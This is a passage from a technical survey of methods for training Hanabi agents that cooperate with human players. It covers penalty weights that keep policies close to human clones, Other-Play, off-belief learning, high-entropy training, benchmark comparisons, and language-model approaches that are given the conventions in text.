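In this formula, λ lies between 0 and 1 and divides the weight between score and human play. Relative to the PPO loss, the penalty gets a quarter of the weight at λ = 0.2 and more than twice the weight at λ = 0.7. Many versions of PPO rescale the estimated gains in each batch of games, so a given λ does not correspond to a fixed number of points. A λ of 0.2 here is unrelated to a λ of 0.2 in piKL.

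The two-player proxies used weights of 0.3 and 0.2, and the three-player proxies 0.1 and 0.15. The clones had often lost all three lives, and this training almost cured them of it:

| Proxy | λ | Score, clone | Score, proxy | Zero-score games, clone | Zero-score games, proxy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Two players, first | 0.3 | 19.6 | 22.55 | 11.4% | 0.10% |
| Two players, second | 0.2 | 19.0 | 22.97 | 17.7% | 0.04% |
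| Three players, first | 0.1 | 5.2 | 20.88 | 75.8% | 0.34% |
| Three players, second | 0.15 | 7.3 | 21.21 | 66.0% | 0.20% |

In exchange, the proxies predict human moves less often than the clones do, about 63% of the time instead of 67% with two players and 44% instead of 51% with three.

Dizdarević and colleagues repeated two of these runs with λ set to zero and no other changes. Both policies quickly became bad at the game, even with copies of themselves, then improved slowly without reaching a stable level. In the two-player game, the unpenalised policy averaged about 1 point when paired with the clone it started from, compared with almost 22 for the proxy trained from the same clone. In the three-player game, playing with proxies raised the clone's score by almost 12 points but the unpenalised policy's by only about 3, from 3.99 to 6.93.

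### What the direction of the penalty changes

The proxies' penalty measures the divergence from the clone to the policy, whereas the rule at the start of this section measures it from the policy to the clone. Reversing the order changes the best policy to

$$\pi(a)=\frac{\lambda\,\rho(a)}{\mu-Q(a)},$$

where μ is a number slightly above the highest value, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. The exponential has gone, so an action's probability now shrinks much more slowly as λ falls. Here are the same three hints under both penalties:

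| Penalty | λ | Ordinary | Less common | Odd |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Policy to clone | 0.1 | 8% | 8% | 84% |
| Clone to policy | 0.1 | 14% | 6% | 80% |
| Policy to clone | 0.01 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 100% |
| Clone to policy | 0.01 | 1.4% | 0.6% | 98% |

The proxies' version of the penalty uses a divergence that grows without limit if the proxy abandons any move people make. This is useful in a stand-in for human players, because people choose among several reasonable moves and the proxy should keep all of them.

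The clone-to-policy penalty is much weaker against invented signals than the policy-to-clone penalty. Suppose a hint about useless cards is worth one point more than the ordinary hint, but the clone gives it only one time in 10,000. With λ at 0.5, a policy trained with the policy-to-clone penalty gives the strange hint 0.07% of the time. With the clone-to-policy penalty, it does so half the time, because it still gives the ordinary hint often enough to keep the penalty low.

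Jacob and colleagues used both directions of the penalty and didn't find the exact form critical. The tree search they ran in chess and Go implicitly applies the clone-to-policy version. But in Hanabi they report results only for the policy-to-clone version, with the fixed clone as the simulated partner. In self-play training, the partner is a copy that can learn what a strange hint means, making the hint more valuable. The direction may therefore matter more for the proxies than it did in Jacob and colleagues' experiments. A builder worried about invented signals should prefer the policy-to-clone version or try both.

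### The same training with eight penalty weights

To see what λ does, Dizdarević and colleagues trained a new two-player clone and continued its training with eight different weights, from 0 to 0.70. Everything else stayed the same, and each run lasted 20 billion steps. They then had each policy play 5,000 games with itself and tested it on human moves held back from training. The clone averages 19.53 with a copy of itself, and the last column shows whether a policy does better or worse than that when it plays with the clone:

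| λ | Perfect games | Zero-score games | Human moves predicted | Loss on human moves | With the clone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0 | 143 | 0 | 32.7% | 7.385 | Far worse |
| 0.01 | 247 | 0 | 43.3% | 1.369 | Far worse |
| 0.08 | 1,351 | 0 | 57.1% | 0.725 | Generally better |
| 0.13 | 1,599 | 0 | 60.5% | 0.628 | Generally better |
| 0.20 | 1,821 | 0 | 63.4% | 0.548 | Generally better |
| 0.30 | 1,564 | 3 | 65.6% | 0.495 | Generally better |
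| 0.50 | 1,280 | 21 | 66.3% | 0.481 | Generally better |
| 0.70 | 1,166 | 113 | 66.8% | 0.469 | Generally better |
| Clone | – | – | 67.4% | 0.468 | – |

All eight policies scored well above the clone in self-play. The highest average was 23.42, at λ = 0.13, and the lowest averages were at the ends of the range, λ = 0 and λ = 0.70.

The run at λ = 0 is direct evidence of convention drift. The policy began with the clone's conventions and ended up better than the clone in self-play, but when paired with the clone it scored far lower than the clone does with itself. That low score rules out a purely harmless explanation for the lower rate of predicted moves, such as a preference for different but equally clear hints. Among the other trained policies, it did worse with those that had stayed closer to human play.

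Its loss on human moves implies that it typically gave the move the person made a probability of about 0.06%, compared with 58% for the policy at λ = 0.20. The policy at λ = 0.01 also drifted from human play, so adding a penalty does not by itself prevent drift.

Most of the gain in predicting human moves comes at small values of λ. Raising λ from 0 to 0.08 adds 24 percentage points to the share of human moves predicted, while raising it from 0.20 to 0.70 adds only 3.4. The clone's old weakness also returns over that second range, with 113 games scoring zero at λ = 0.70, because a heavy penalty preserves the clone's mistakes along with its conventions.

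Dizdarević and colleagues also found that the divergence rose in the first few updates of every training run. They think this was because the score dominated the loss while the value estimates were still untrained, which fits the earlier argument that inaccurate estimates can push a clone away from good human moves. Afterwards the divergence fell in the runs with heavier penalties and kept growing in those with lighter ones. A policy with a light penalty may therefore look acceptable partway through training while still drifting away from human play.

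### Does playing like people cost points?

In this experiment, a policy did not have to give up score to stay close to human play. The policy at λ = 0.20 predicted almost twice as many human moves as the one at λ = 0, and it reached a perfect score in 36% of its games, compared with 3%.

With λ at zero, a perfect training method would find the policy with the highest possible self-play score, so adding a penalty could not raise that score. The result therefore shows that the unpenalised run got stuck short of that policy. The plain self-play policies that Chirra and colleagues tested started with no human conventions and averaged 24.53, about a point more than the best policy here. The two projects trained their policies differently, so the gap is only a rough estimate of how much staying close to human play lowers the self-play score.

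A penalty can help an imperfect method in at least two ways. It keeps a working signalling code in place while the policy learns to avoid blunders, so training doesn't have to replace that code with another. It also keeps the game in positions where predictions about the partner are reliable, which is probably why the Hanabi players using piKL scored higher with a small penalty than with none.

Other games give similar results. In chess, adding a light search to a human model raised its accuracy in predicting the moves of players rated around 1900 from 53.2% to 54.3%. Some settings that improved prediction also won more than 90% of games against the model alone. In Diplomacy, where seven players compete and form alliances, Jacob and colleagues found a small penalty that made search both score higher and predict human moves better. Outside games, *Human-Compatible Driving Partners through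 Data-Regularized Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Cornelisse and Vinitsky, 2024) describes simulated drivers trained in self-play with a small penalty for leaving a policy based on 30 minutes of imperfect human driving. The drivers reached their goals 93% of the time and collided 3% of the time.

However, the Hanabi experiment used only one set of training settings, and the settings matter. Self-play scores collapsed in the runs that repeated the proxies' training without a penalty, but the run at λ = 0 in the eight-weight experiment stayed well above the clone. Dizdarević and colleagues confirm that the collapse doesn't occur with some other settings, so a better-tuned run without a penalty might also have beaten the policy at λ = 0.20.

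PPO usually includes an entropy bonus, a small reward for spreading probability over many actions. This is equivalent to a policy-to-reference penalty whose reference policy picks moves uniformly at random, so the run at λ = 0 still had a weak pull towards random play. Its entropy bonus was at least 100 times as large as those used for the proxies. *Entropy is all you need for Inter-Seed Cross-Play in Hanabi* (2025) reports that the size of this bonus strongly affects how well separately trained policies play together. The bonus could also have affected both the score and the drift here.

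The experiment refutes the claim that a penalty for leaving human play must lower the score, but it doesn't show that the best human-like policy would beat the best self-play policy. For a policy that will play with people, losing self-play points matters less than misunderstanding its partners. The policies at λ = 0 and λ = 0.01 lost far more points by misunderstanding the clone than any penalty took off the self-play score.

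### Choosing the penalty weight

No single value of λ suits every method, but a builder can find a reasonable one in five steps:

1. **Decide what the policy is for.** A stand-in for human players should predict their moves well and may keep some of their mistakes. A partner should avoid the mistakes. Set the largest acceptable drop in predicted human moves before looking at any scores.
2. **Find a starting point.** With the exponential rule, choose how many points an unusual hint must gain to replace a normal one. If a hint that people give one-fourteenth as often should need a full point, λ is 1/ln 14, or about 0.38. With the mixed loss used for the proxies, this conversion doesn't work, and their own range of 0.1 to 0.3 is a better start.
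3. **Train with several weights.** Include zero, and space the others by a constant ratio, such as 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. Use several random seeds for each. Then repeat part of the comparison with a different entropy bonus, to check that the best λ doesn't depend on it.
4. **Test throughout training.** Record the self-play score, the number of zero-score games, the share of human moves predicted and the divergence from the clone. Also have the policy play with a second clone, trained on separate games, because it may have learned to exploit the first.
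5. **Reject the policies that have drifted, then choose by purpose.** A policy that does worse with a clone than the clone does with its own copy has probably lost conventions that the clone relies on.

In the eight-weight experiment, the fifth step eliminates λ = 0 and λ = 0.01. A weight of 0.30 is a sensible choice for a human stand-in, since that policy predicted nearly as many human moves as the clone and scored zero in only three of 5,000 games. A weight of 0.20 looks better for a partner. That policy had the highest number of perfect games and never scored zero, and the share of human moves it predicted was 2.9 percentage points higher than for the policy at 0.13, which had the highest average score.

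Different symptoms point to a λ that is too small or too large:

| λ is probably too small if | λ is probably too large if |
|---|---|
| Self-play improves while play with the clone gets worse | The policy still loses all three lives in positions where the clone does |
| The divergence is still rising late in training | The divergence stays near zero and the score barely improves |
| The loss on human moves climbs steeply | A lower λ raises the score with almost no drop in predicted human moves |
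| Separate runs score badly with each other | |

These measurements are averages, so they can miss the loss of a rare convention. In the three-player games mentioned earlier, the Will-Hanabi bot had a chance to start a simple finesse on only 0.35% of its turns. If a policy stopped giving finesses, the share of human moves it predicts would fall by at most about a third of a percentage point, which is less than the difference between λ = 0.50 and λ = 0.70. A builder who wants to keep the finesse has to test for it directly at every penalty weight.

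## Working with few human games or none

When people play in person, a developer may have only a few dozen recorded games, or none. Some training methods need no human games. They make arbitrary codes fail during training, so that separate runs settle on the same signals. The aim, known as zero-shot coordination, is for a policy to play well in its first game with a policy that someone else has trained independently. People may still not understand the signals that these policies share.

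### Other-Play

In self-play, any code works because both players attach the same meaning to each label. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, took that advantage away. In their method, a policy trains with a copy of itself that sees the game under different labels. It maximises

$$J_{\mathrm{OP}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\left[J(\pi,\phi(\pi))\right],$$

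where Φ is the set of relabellings that leave the rules and scores unchanged, and φ(π) is the same policy acting under the relabelling φ. Every relabelling is equally likely.

Suppose two strangers each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same one, they score 1 point for any of the first nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents trained by self-play learn to pull one of the nine and score 1 with their training partners. But the nine differ only in their labels, so a partner from another run picks the same lever one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. Other-Play shuffles the nine levers during training, so each of them averages only 0.11 there too, while the tenth still scores 0.9. Agents from every run therefore learn to pull the tenth lever.

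The earlier game with two signals has no such exception. Swapping the labels A and B turns Bob's q into 1 − q, so the objective becomes

$$\tfrac12 J(p,q)+\tfrac12 J(p,1-q)=\tfrac12$$

for any p and q. No code does better than guessing, and if Bob can earn 0.9 by ignoring the signal, he learns to ignore it. Other-Play can discourage a code that depends only on labels, but it can't work out which code people use.

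In Hanabi, the relabellings are the 120 ways to rearrange the five colours. Suppose a policy names green to mean "discard your first card". Its partner sees green one time in five and another colour the rest of the time, so the code usually fails. Hu and colleagues added this relabelling to a self-play method based on the simplified action decoder described earlier. They also tried an extra task, in which the network predicts whether a card is playable, safe to discard or unknown. For each version they trained 12 policies, using four network designs and three seeds:

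| Training | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---:|---:|
| Basic method | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With relabelling | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Relabelling barely lowered self-play scores and made agents from separate training runs far more compatible. The prediction task alone helped slightly more, although it doesn't address labels. Hu and colleagues think it encourages players to act on the literal content of hints. An agent trained with both methods did better than a self-play agent in a small trial with people.

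Relabelling the colours doesn't rule out codes that treat them all alike, such as the earlier one for playing the fifth card. In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) showed more generally that several incompatible policies can tie for the highest value of the Other-Play objective, and that Other-Play has no consistent way to choose among them. They proved that adding a tie-breaking rule solves the formal problem. But zero-shot coordination is meant to avoid arbitrary tie-breaks, so they concluded that the formal problem doesn't capture its aims.

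Hanabi experiments by Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, show how much such a choice of convention can matter. Other-Play consistently learned to use rank hints to ask for a play. The researchers trained a partner to use colour hints instead by giving it extra reward, early in training, for naming colours. Other-Play policies averaged 22.81 points with the rank-hint partner and 4.05 with the colour-hint partner.

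Other-Play also needs its builder to list the relabellings in advance, which is easy for Hanabi's colours but harder in games with less obvious symmetries. On the Overcooked V2 layout where self-play policies average 154 with their usual partners and −55 with partners from other training runs, Chirra and colleagues report averages of 122 and 4 for Other-Play. Relabelling made bad failures between separately trained players less common there, but they still barely cooperated.

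### Off-belief learning

Off-belief learning controls what players may infer from a hint. When a player interprets past moves, it assumes that everyone had been following a fixed policy π₀. When it plans ahead, it assumes that everyone will follow the policy in training, π₁. For each action a, the policy learns the value

$$Q(a\mid\tau)=\sum_h B_{\pi_0}(h\mid\tau)\,V_{\pi_1}(h,\tau,a).$$

Here h is a hand the player might hold, B is its probability given the history τ if all past moves came from π₀, and V is the expected number of further points if everyone follows π₁ after action a.

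At level 1, π₀ moves at random. A random player's choice of hint carries no message beyond the hint's literal content, so the policy can rely only on that content. It still learns to give useful hints, because it is trained as if its partner will act sensibly on the information.

A toy game shows why it helps to treat the past and the future differently. Alice sees a cat or a dog, each equally likely. She can signal to Bob with a light without losing points, lose 5 points to remove a barrier so that he sees the animal, or end the game and gain 1 point. If the game continues, Bob can guess the animal, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or decline to guess and gain 0.5 points.

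Self-play policies use the light, and when Hu and colleagues paired policies from separate runs, about half the pairs scored 10 and the rest scored −10. A level-1 Bob learns nothing from the light, so guessing would score 0 on average, and he takes the 0.5 instead. Alice therefore expects to score 0.5 by using the light, 1 by ending the game, and 10 − 5 = 5 by removing the barrier, so she removes the barrier in every run. If she expected Bob's future moves to be random as well, she would end the game, because showing him the animal wouldn't help.

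Each later level uses the previous level's policy as its π₀. In the earlier example where Alice names red at the start of a game, the literal content gives Bob a 30% chance that the card is playable. With some invented hint probabilities, his belief might change like this:

| Bob's level | Alice names red if it is a 1 | Alice names red if it is another card | Bob's belief that it is a 1 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
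| 1 | no difference | no difference | 30% |
| 2 | 60% | 10% | 72% |
| 3 | 90% | 2% | 95% |

The probabilities in each row are those of the policy one level down. A level-1 Alice already prefers hints about useful cards, because Bob can act on them soon. A level-2 Bob expects this and plays the card after one hint. A level-2 Alice therefore has a strong reason not to name red if the card is a red 4, which makes the hint even clearer to a level-3 Bob. The convention "a colour hint means play" develops from literal hints, without any agreement between the players.

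In principle, each level has only one possible result. On the last turn, the best move depends on what the player believes about the hidden cards, and π₀ fixes those beliefs. The same reasoning then determines the move before it, and so on back to the start. In ordinary self-play, the beliefs depend on the policy still in training, so several codes can be stable. Hu and colleagues proved that each level has a single result in games where players take turns, assuming exact calculation and a fixed, small amount of randomness in the choice of moves.

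Hanabi is too large for an exact calculation, so they trained each level in four steps:

1. Play many games with π₀, and train a network to predict a player's hidden hand from what the player has seen.
2. At each turn of a new game, draw a possible hand from this network in place of the real one.
3. Simulate the player's chosen move and the partner's reply under the current π₁.
4. Train the value of the move towards the points scored, plus the estimated value of the player's next turn.

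Giving an ordinary self-play policy the literal card probabilities as an extra input wouldn't stop the players from inventing a code on top of them.

Hu and colleagues trained four levels with five seeds each. Besides the partners that used rank and colour hints, they tested the policies with a clone of players on an online board game site:

| Policy | Self-play | Cross-play | With clone | With rank-hint partner | With colour-hint partner |
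|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 | 10.83 | 13.21 |
| Level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 | 15.99 | 18.74 |
| Level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 | 15.61 | 20.68 |
| Level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 | 22.81 | 4.05 |

A policy can therefore score almost 21 points using hints only for their literal content. At level 1, more than 60% of the cards it plays are ones whose colour and rank it already knows.

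Most of the improvement with the clone comes at level 2. The next two levels together add only 0.73 points, and with three players level 2 does best. Higher-level policies do worse with the partner that uses rank hints but better with the one that uses colour hints.

These levels account for helpful hints better than for agreed signals. For example, literal play does little to lead the next level to use the leftmost unhinted card for a finesse. This may be why Fukushima and Puphal found so little use of hints about a different card even at level 5. Hu and colleagues also note that people make their discards predictable on purpose, which off-belief learning doesn't reproduce, and that they can form new conventions with a partner during a game.

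The method also takes a lot of computation and needs a simulator that can restart the game from imagined hands. Small errors can build up from level to level, and in the toy game, separate runs began to diverge at higher levels.

### High-entropy training

A simpler approach keeps ordinary self-play but greatly increases the entropy bonus for varied moves. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, studied how this affects agreement between runs. If α is the size of the bonus, the players in the two-signal game settle where

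$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{2q-1}{\alpha},$$

with the same equation for Bob when p and q change places. At α = 0.25, a run can end near 0.98 or near 0.02, which are opposite codes. Above α = 0.5, the only solution is p = q = 1/2. All runs then agree, but their signals carry no information.

The result is better if one code has a small advantage. Suppose a correct reading earns 1.2 points under the first code, perhaps because that code fits what the hints literally say, and 1 point under the opposite code. With α at 1, every run settles at about p = q = 0.555. After training, the builder makes both players always take their more likely option, which turns the slight preference into a reliable signal, and the pair scores 1.2. With a very small bonus, a run that started close to the opposite code would have stayed there and scored 1.

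Forkel and colleagues proved that every game of this general kind has a finite threshold for α. Above it, training leads to the same policy from any starting point, and that policy treats interchangeable labels alike. The proof assumes exact updates in infinitely small steps, with separate probabilities for every situation. An earlier version of the paper also covered noisy updates in larger steps, but they found a mistake in that part of the proof and now offer that result as a conjecture.

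The form of the bonus matters too. PPO's bonus rewards randomness only in the current move. Some other methods also reward a move for leading to situations with many options later, which can encourage a training run to commit to an arbitrary code, and the theorem doesn't hold for these methods.

High-entropy training costs score when a good plan only works if the partner carries it out reliably. In Forkel and colleagues' version of the cat-and-dog game, Bob gets 1 point for not guessing, and they tried two prices for showing him the animal. At α = 8.3, which is just above the threshold, Bob still plays quite randomly. Even after he sees the animal, he names it correctly only about 70% of the time, names the wrong one 6% of the time and otherwise declines to guess. This earns about 6.6 points on average:

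| Price of showing the animal | Average result during training | Ending the game | Best result with a reliable Bob |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 3.6 | 1 | 7 |
| 8 | −1.4 | 1 | 2 |

When showing the animal takes 3 points off the score, Alice learns to show it, and the pair scores 7 once the randomness is removed. When showing it takes off 8 points, she learns to end the game instead. Removing the randomness afterwards can't make her switch to the better plan of showing the animal, because she never learned to prefer it.

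In Hanabi, the price turned out to be small. Forkel and colleagues trained four policies for each setting, or five with five players, and had them always take the most likely action in the tests. The low bonus was 0.01. The high one was 0.05, or 0.08 with five players:

| Players | Low bonus: self-play | Low bonus: inter-seed | High bonus: self-play | High bonus: inter-seed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
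| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

With two players, the higher bonus raised the inter-seed score by nine points and lowered the self-play score by 0.03. With five players, it lowered the self-play score by more, though a different network design scored 23.73 in self-play and 23.59 in inter-seed play.

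In Chirra and colleagues' games with three to five players, self-play policies from different seeds played together almost perfectly. Their self-play scores are within 0.03 points of those from Forkel and colleagues' second network design with the high bonus, so they were probably high-entropy policies too. In that case, they aren't evidence that plain self-play produces compatible runs with more than two players.

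The right bonus varies with the network and the game. Networks that saw only the latest observation needed a much larger bonus than networks with a memory. In Yokai, another cooperative card game, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the bonus was so large that the policies could hardly learn. A builder should therefore try a wide range of values and measure cross-play at each one after removing the policies' randomness.

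### No human games against a thousand

The first leaderboard of the AH2AC2 benchmark compares methods that use no human games with methods that use a small set. Dizdarević and colleagues allowed 1,000 two-player games for training and another 858 for choosing among the trained policies. Leaving out the language models, these were the results with the human proxies:

| Method | Human training games | Mean score | Median score | Loss on human moves |
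|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 0 | 21.04 | 22 | 1.33 |
| Best response to a clone | 1,000 | 19.41 | 20 | 10.82 |
| Fictitious co-play | 0 | 14.01 | 16 | 3.52 |
| Other-Play | 0 | 13.91 | 19 | 7.81 |
| Self-play with a penalty for leaving the clone | 1,000 | 12.76 | 15 | 0.96 |
| Plain self-play | 0 | 10.16 | 14 | 12.60 |
| Clone | 1,000 | 2.12 | 0 | 0.86 |

Fictitious co-play trains a best response to a varied group of partners. Here the group consisted of 36 self-play policies, each saved at four stages of training.

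Off-belief learning came first without using any human games, and finished only 1.7 points below the 22.76 that the proxies average when playing each other. The clone came last, scoring zero in at least half its games. It predicted 46% of human moves, compared with 67% for a clone trained on the full dataset.

Using this clone as the reference hurt the penalised policy's performance. The proxies were trained with the same recipe but about 100 times as many games. The clone, trained on only 1,000 games, is often wrong in unfamiliar positions, and the penalty probably kept the policy close to the clone's mistakes. A builder with so little data might need a penalty weight well below the range that suited the proxies.

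A best response to a clone made much better use of the same small dataset. It first learns to play well in self-play, and then needs the clone only to learn how people tend to react. The best response to a clone of the full dataset averaged 22.59, so the extra human games added about three points, enough to overtake off-belief learning.

The comparison doesn't isolate the value of human data, because the methods also used different networks. The clone and the penalised policy had memory of earlier turns, but the best response didn't. Dizdarević and colleagues also used an off-belief policy that its developers had already trained, and included only one run each of plain self-play and fictitious co-play.

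The order changed with three players, where no off-belief policy was available to test. The penalised policy averaged 14.03 and the best response 11.89. The two-player result therefore only weakly supports always preferring a best response when data are scarce.

Builders also can't find the best partner by comparing losses on human moves. The clone predicted people's moves best but scored worst. The best response had the second-highest score, although it typically gave the person's actual move a probability of about 0.002%. A builder with a small dataset who picks the policy with the lowest loss could end up with one that loses most of its games.

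The approaches could be combined by using a clone as π₀ in off-belief learning, which doesn't require a random starting policy, though this is untested. The new policy would interpret past hints as the people in the records meant them, but choose its own moves to maximise score. It would still misinterpret hints in positions where the clone is unreliable.

### Why proxy scores from two papers don't match

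Chirra and colleagues later tested level-4 off-belief learning with the AH2AC2 proxies as well. It averaged 19.70, 1.34 points less than on the leaderboard.

The proxies also seem to have played differently. They averaged 23.80 in self-play in Chirra and colleagues' tests, compared with 22.55 and 22.97 when Dizdarević and colleagues introduced them. A gap of about a point over thousands of games is too large to be chance, so the versions or settings probably differed. Chirra and colleagues also averaged over four trained policies and played 1,024 games for each pairing and seat, whereas the leaderboard result comes from one entry and 1,000 games.

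Scores are therefore comparable within each paper but not between papers. For example, policies that Chirra and colleagues trained with the H-Group conventions supplied in words averaged up to 21.75 with the proxies, 2.05 points above off-belief learning in the same tests. Comparing 21.75 with the leaderboard's 21.04 would wrongly suggest an advantage of only 0.71.

### Agreement between seeds and agreement with people

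Separate runs can agree on signals that people don't follow. Chirra and colleagues' two-player tests of the methods compared earlier, along with level-6 off-belief learning, show this in Hanabi:

| Method | Inter-seed cross-play | With human proxies | With Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain self-play | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| High-entropy training | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
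| Off-belief learning, level 6 | 24.32 | 14.92 | 5.56 |

High-entropy training has the highest agreement between seeds and the lowest score with the proxies. The standard error of that score is 0.09, compared with 1.54 for plain self-play, so all its runs do about equally badly. Training more seeds and keeping the best one would hardly help, because the runs share a code that the proxies don't follow. It might help more with plain self-play, where a lucky run could work better with people.

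The two off-belief policies score almost five points apart when paired with the proxies, though both agree closely with other runs of their own method. The level-6 policy has the higher inter-seed score but does worse with the proxies, so choosing by inter-seed score would have selected the worse partner. The extra levels may not be responsible for the drop, because the level-6 policy used PPO and the level-4 policy used Q-learning.

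Hu and colleagues had been more optimistic, arguing that the progress of off-belief learning in cross-play carried over to play with human-like partners. Both scores did rise from level 1 to level 4, but their comparison with other methods supports this less well. Other-Play averaged 21.77 in cross-play and 8.55 with the clone of human players. K-level reasoning, in which each policy learns a best response to the level below, scored lower in cross-play, averaging 17.17, but higher with the clone, averaging 13.03.

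Inter-seed cross-play is still a useful early test because it needs no human data. Once several methods pass it, small differences in their cross-play scores are no reason to prefer one. The builder then needs to test the methods with partners that represent the intended players. Level-4 off-belief learning is the best-supported method to try first.

Even that policy is far from good enough for regular H-Group players. All four methods averaged below 6 points with the Will-Hanabi bot. Rules such as which card is the chop and which card a hint focuses on are partly arbitrary, so a policy has to learn them from human games or from someone who explains them.

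## Supplying conventions in words

New H-Group players learn the basics by reading a guide. A builder can give a policy a similar start in four ways: using a language model's reading of the conventions to guide reinforcement learning, adding the conventions to the game as extra actions, asking a language model for every move, or having a language model turn the text into a program.

### Guiding reinforcement learning with an instruction

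*Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (Hu and Sadigh, 2023) uses a language model where other methods use a clone. It illustrates its method, InstructRL, with a game called Say-Select. Five balls lie in front of Alice and Bob, some worth 1 point and the rest worth −1, and only Alice can see their values. She says a number from 1 to 5, and Bob either picks up a ball or ends the game. Any ball he picks up goes back on the table with a value of −1.

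In the natural code, Bob picks up the ball Alice names and stops when she repeats a number. Many other codes score equally well, so nothing in self-play favours this one. In InstructRL, the builder writes "Select the same number as Alice", and a program describes each situation in words, such as "Alice said 1." A language model uses both to estimate how likely each of Bob's actions is, and training favours the likely ones. A language model with about six billion parameters failed to predict when Bob should stop, so the policy had to learn that from the score.

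For Hanabi, Hu and Sadigh asked the language model whether the player should take each action, given the instruction and the situation. Let g(a) be 1 if the model is more likely to answer yes than no, and 0 otherwise. The reference policy and the choice of move are then

$$\rho(a)=\frac{e^{\beta g(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta g(b)}},\qquad a^*=\arg\max_a\left[Q(a)+\lambda\ln\rho(a)\right],$$

where β sets how strongly the answers count. This is the penalty rule from piKL3 with a different reference policy. The sum in ρ is the same for every action, so the rule amounts to giving each approved action a bonus of λβ points. If λβ is 0.25 and the instruction is to ask for plays by naming colours, the policy names red rather than 1 when both are worth 20 points. It still names 1 if that is worth half a point more.

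Hu and Sadigh used different instructions to obtain Hanabi policies that were equally strong but used different signals. The method needs no data from human games, but the language model has to judge the moves correctly. This is easier with an instruction like "name colours to ask for plays" than with the H-Group rules about focus, where the meaning of a hint depends on which cards earlier hints touched.

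### Conventions as extra actions

*Augmenting the action space with conventions to improve multi-agent cooperation in Hanabi* (Bredell, Engelbrecht and Schoeman, 2024) adds conventions to the list of moves a player can choose. Each convention has two steps, one for the player who starts it and one for the player who completes it. For each step, the builder programs a condition that determines when the step is available and a rule that turns it into an ordinary move.

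Suppose Bob holds two red cards, and the left one is a playable red 1. By convention, the focus of a red hint is the leftmost card it touches.

1. Alice can see Bob's hand, so the action "start this convention" becomes available to her. If she chooses it, the program names red.
2. Bob sees only an ordinary red hint that touches two cards. That makes "complete this convention" available to him, and if he chooses it, the program plays the card further left.

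Bob can also decline and make any ordinary move. The players communicate only through the usual moves, and they learn through reinforcement learning when each convention is worth using.

Bredell and colleagues added basic H-Group conventions to Rainbow, the learning method from the 2019 Hanabi challenge:

| Players | Rainbow, self-play | With conventions, self-play | With conventions, cross-play |
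|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 20.64 | 20.65 | 17.02 |
| 3 | 18.71 | 20.32 | 18.60 |
| 4 | 18.00 | 20.09 | 18.56 |
| 5 | 15.26 | 19.05 | 17.69 |

Ordinary Rainbow agents average 2.91 in two-player cross-play. The improvement to 17.02 is probably somewhat overstated, because Bredell and colleagues tested their best agents out of ten runs, while the older figure is an average over many pairs. They also tested the agents only with each other, so the scores don't show how well the agents would play with people.

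This design gives some protection against convention drift because training can change how often a policy uses a convention action but not what the action does. The policy can still develop private codes with its ordinary moves, which made up about 30% of its choices. It can also neglect a convention. The agents had trouble learning to use the chop, which Bredell and colleagues attribute to Rainbow's lack of memory. The main drawback is that someone has to program every convention by hand.

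### Asking a language model for every move

A language model can also read the conventions and play the game itself. Dizdarević and colleagues tried this in 2025 with DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step, without training it on Hanabi. On each turn, they sent it the rules, a description of the position and, in one version, a text on the H-Group conventions. The model had to summarise the position, compare the promising moves, pick one and explain its choice.

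With the two-player human proxies, it averaged 5.43 points without the conventions and 9.91 with them. The 4.5-point gap is probably too large to be luck, although each result comes from only 100 games. Even with the conventions, the median score was zero, so the team lost all three lives in at least about half its games. With three players, the conventions made almost no difference, and the averages were 14.38 and 14.62.

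The prompt may have held the model back. It included an instruction to play a card only when certain that it was playable, but following a play hint requires trusting the partner before being certain. It also listed which hints had touched each card and what the partners had just done, but not the full order of earlier hints. A player who delays responding to a hint may therefore be unable to work out later which card was its focus.

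### Codes that language models consider natural

Without a shared text, language models tend to rely on conventions that their partners don't share. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* reports tests in nine small games, including the earlier cat-and-dog game. In that game, Alice can guarantee 5 points by showing Bob the animal or try for 10 by signalling with the light.

In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini noted that neither meaning of the light was inherently better, but decided that "on" usually stands for the cat. GPT-5.2 reasoned that "on" naturally means the dog. GPT-5.2 did worse when the researchers told it that its partner was an identical copy. As Alice, it then showed Bob the animal about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and otherwise turned the light on for either animal.

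The researchers then gave both players the same written principles for coordinating with a stranger, and the pairs consistently took the guaranteed 5 points. General principles can steer players away from arbitrary codes, but players need the conventions themselves to know which card is the chop.

### Turning the text into a program

Chirra and colleagues used coding agents, which are language models with tools for editing and running code. As in their Overcooked experiments, each agent had up to two hours to write and revise a program. It had no access to the internet or the simulator's source code, and it kept a log of what it tried and why. The finished program played without help from the language model.

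Each model wrote six Hanabi programs, each in a new session with a differently worded prompt and no access to the work from other sessions. In one condition the agents got only the rules. In the other they also got H-Group's Level 1 documentation, with worked examples.

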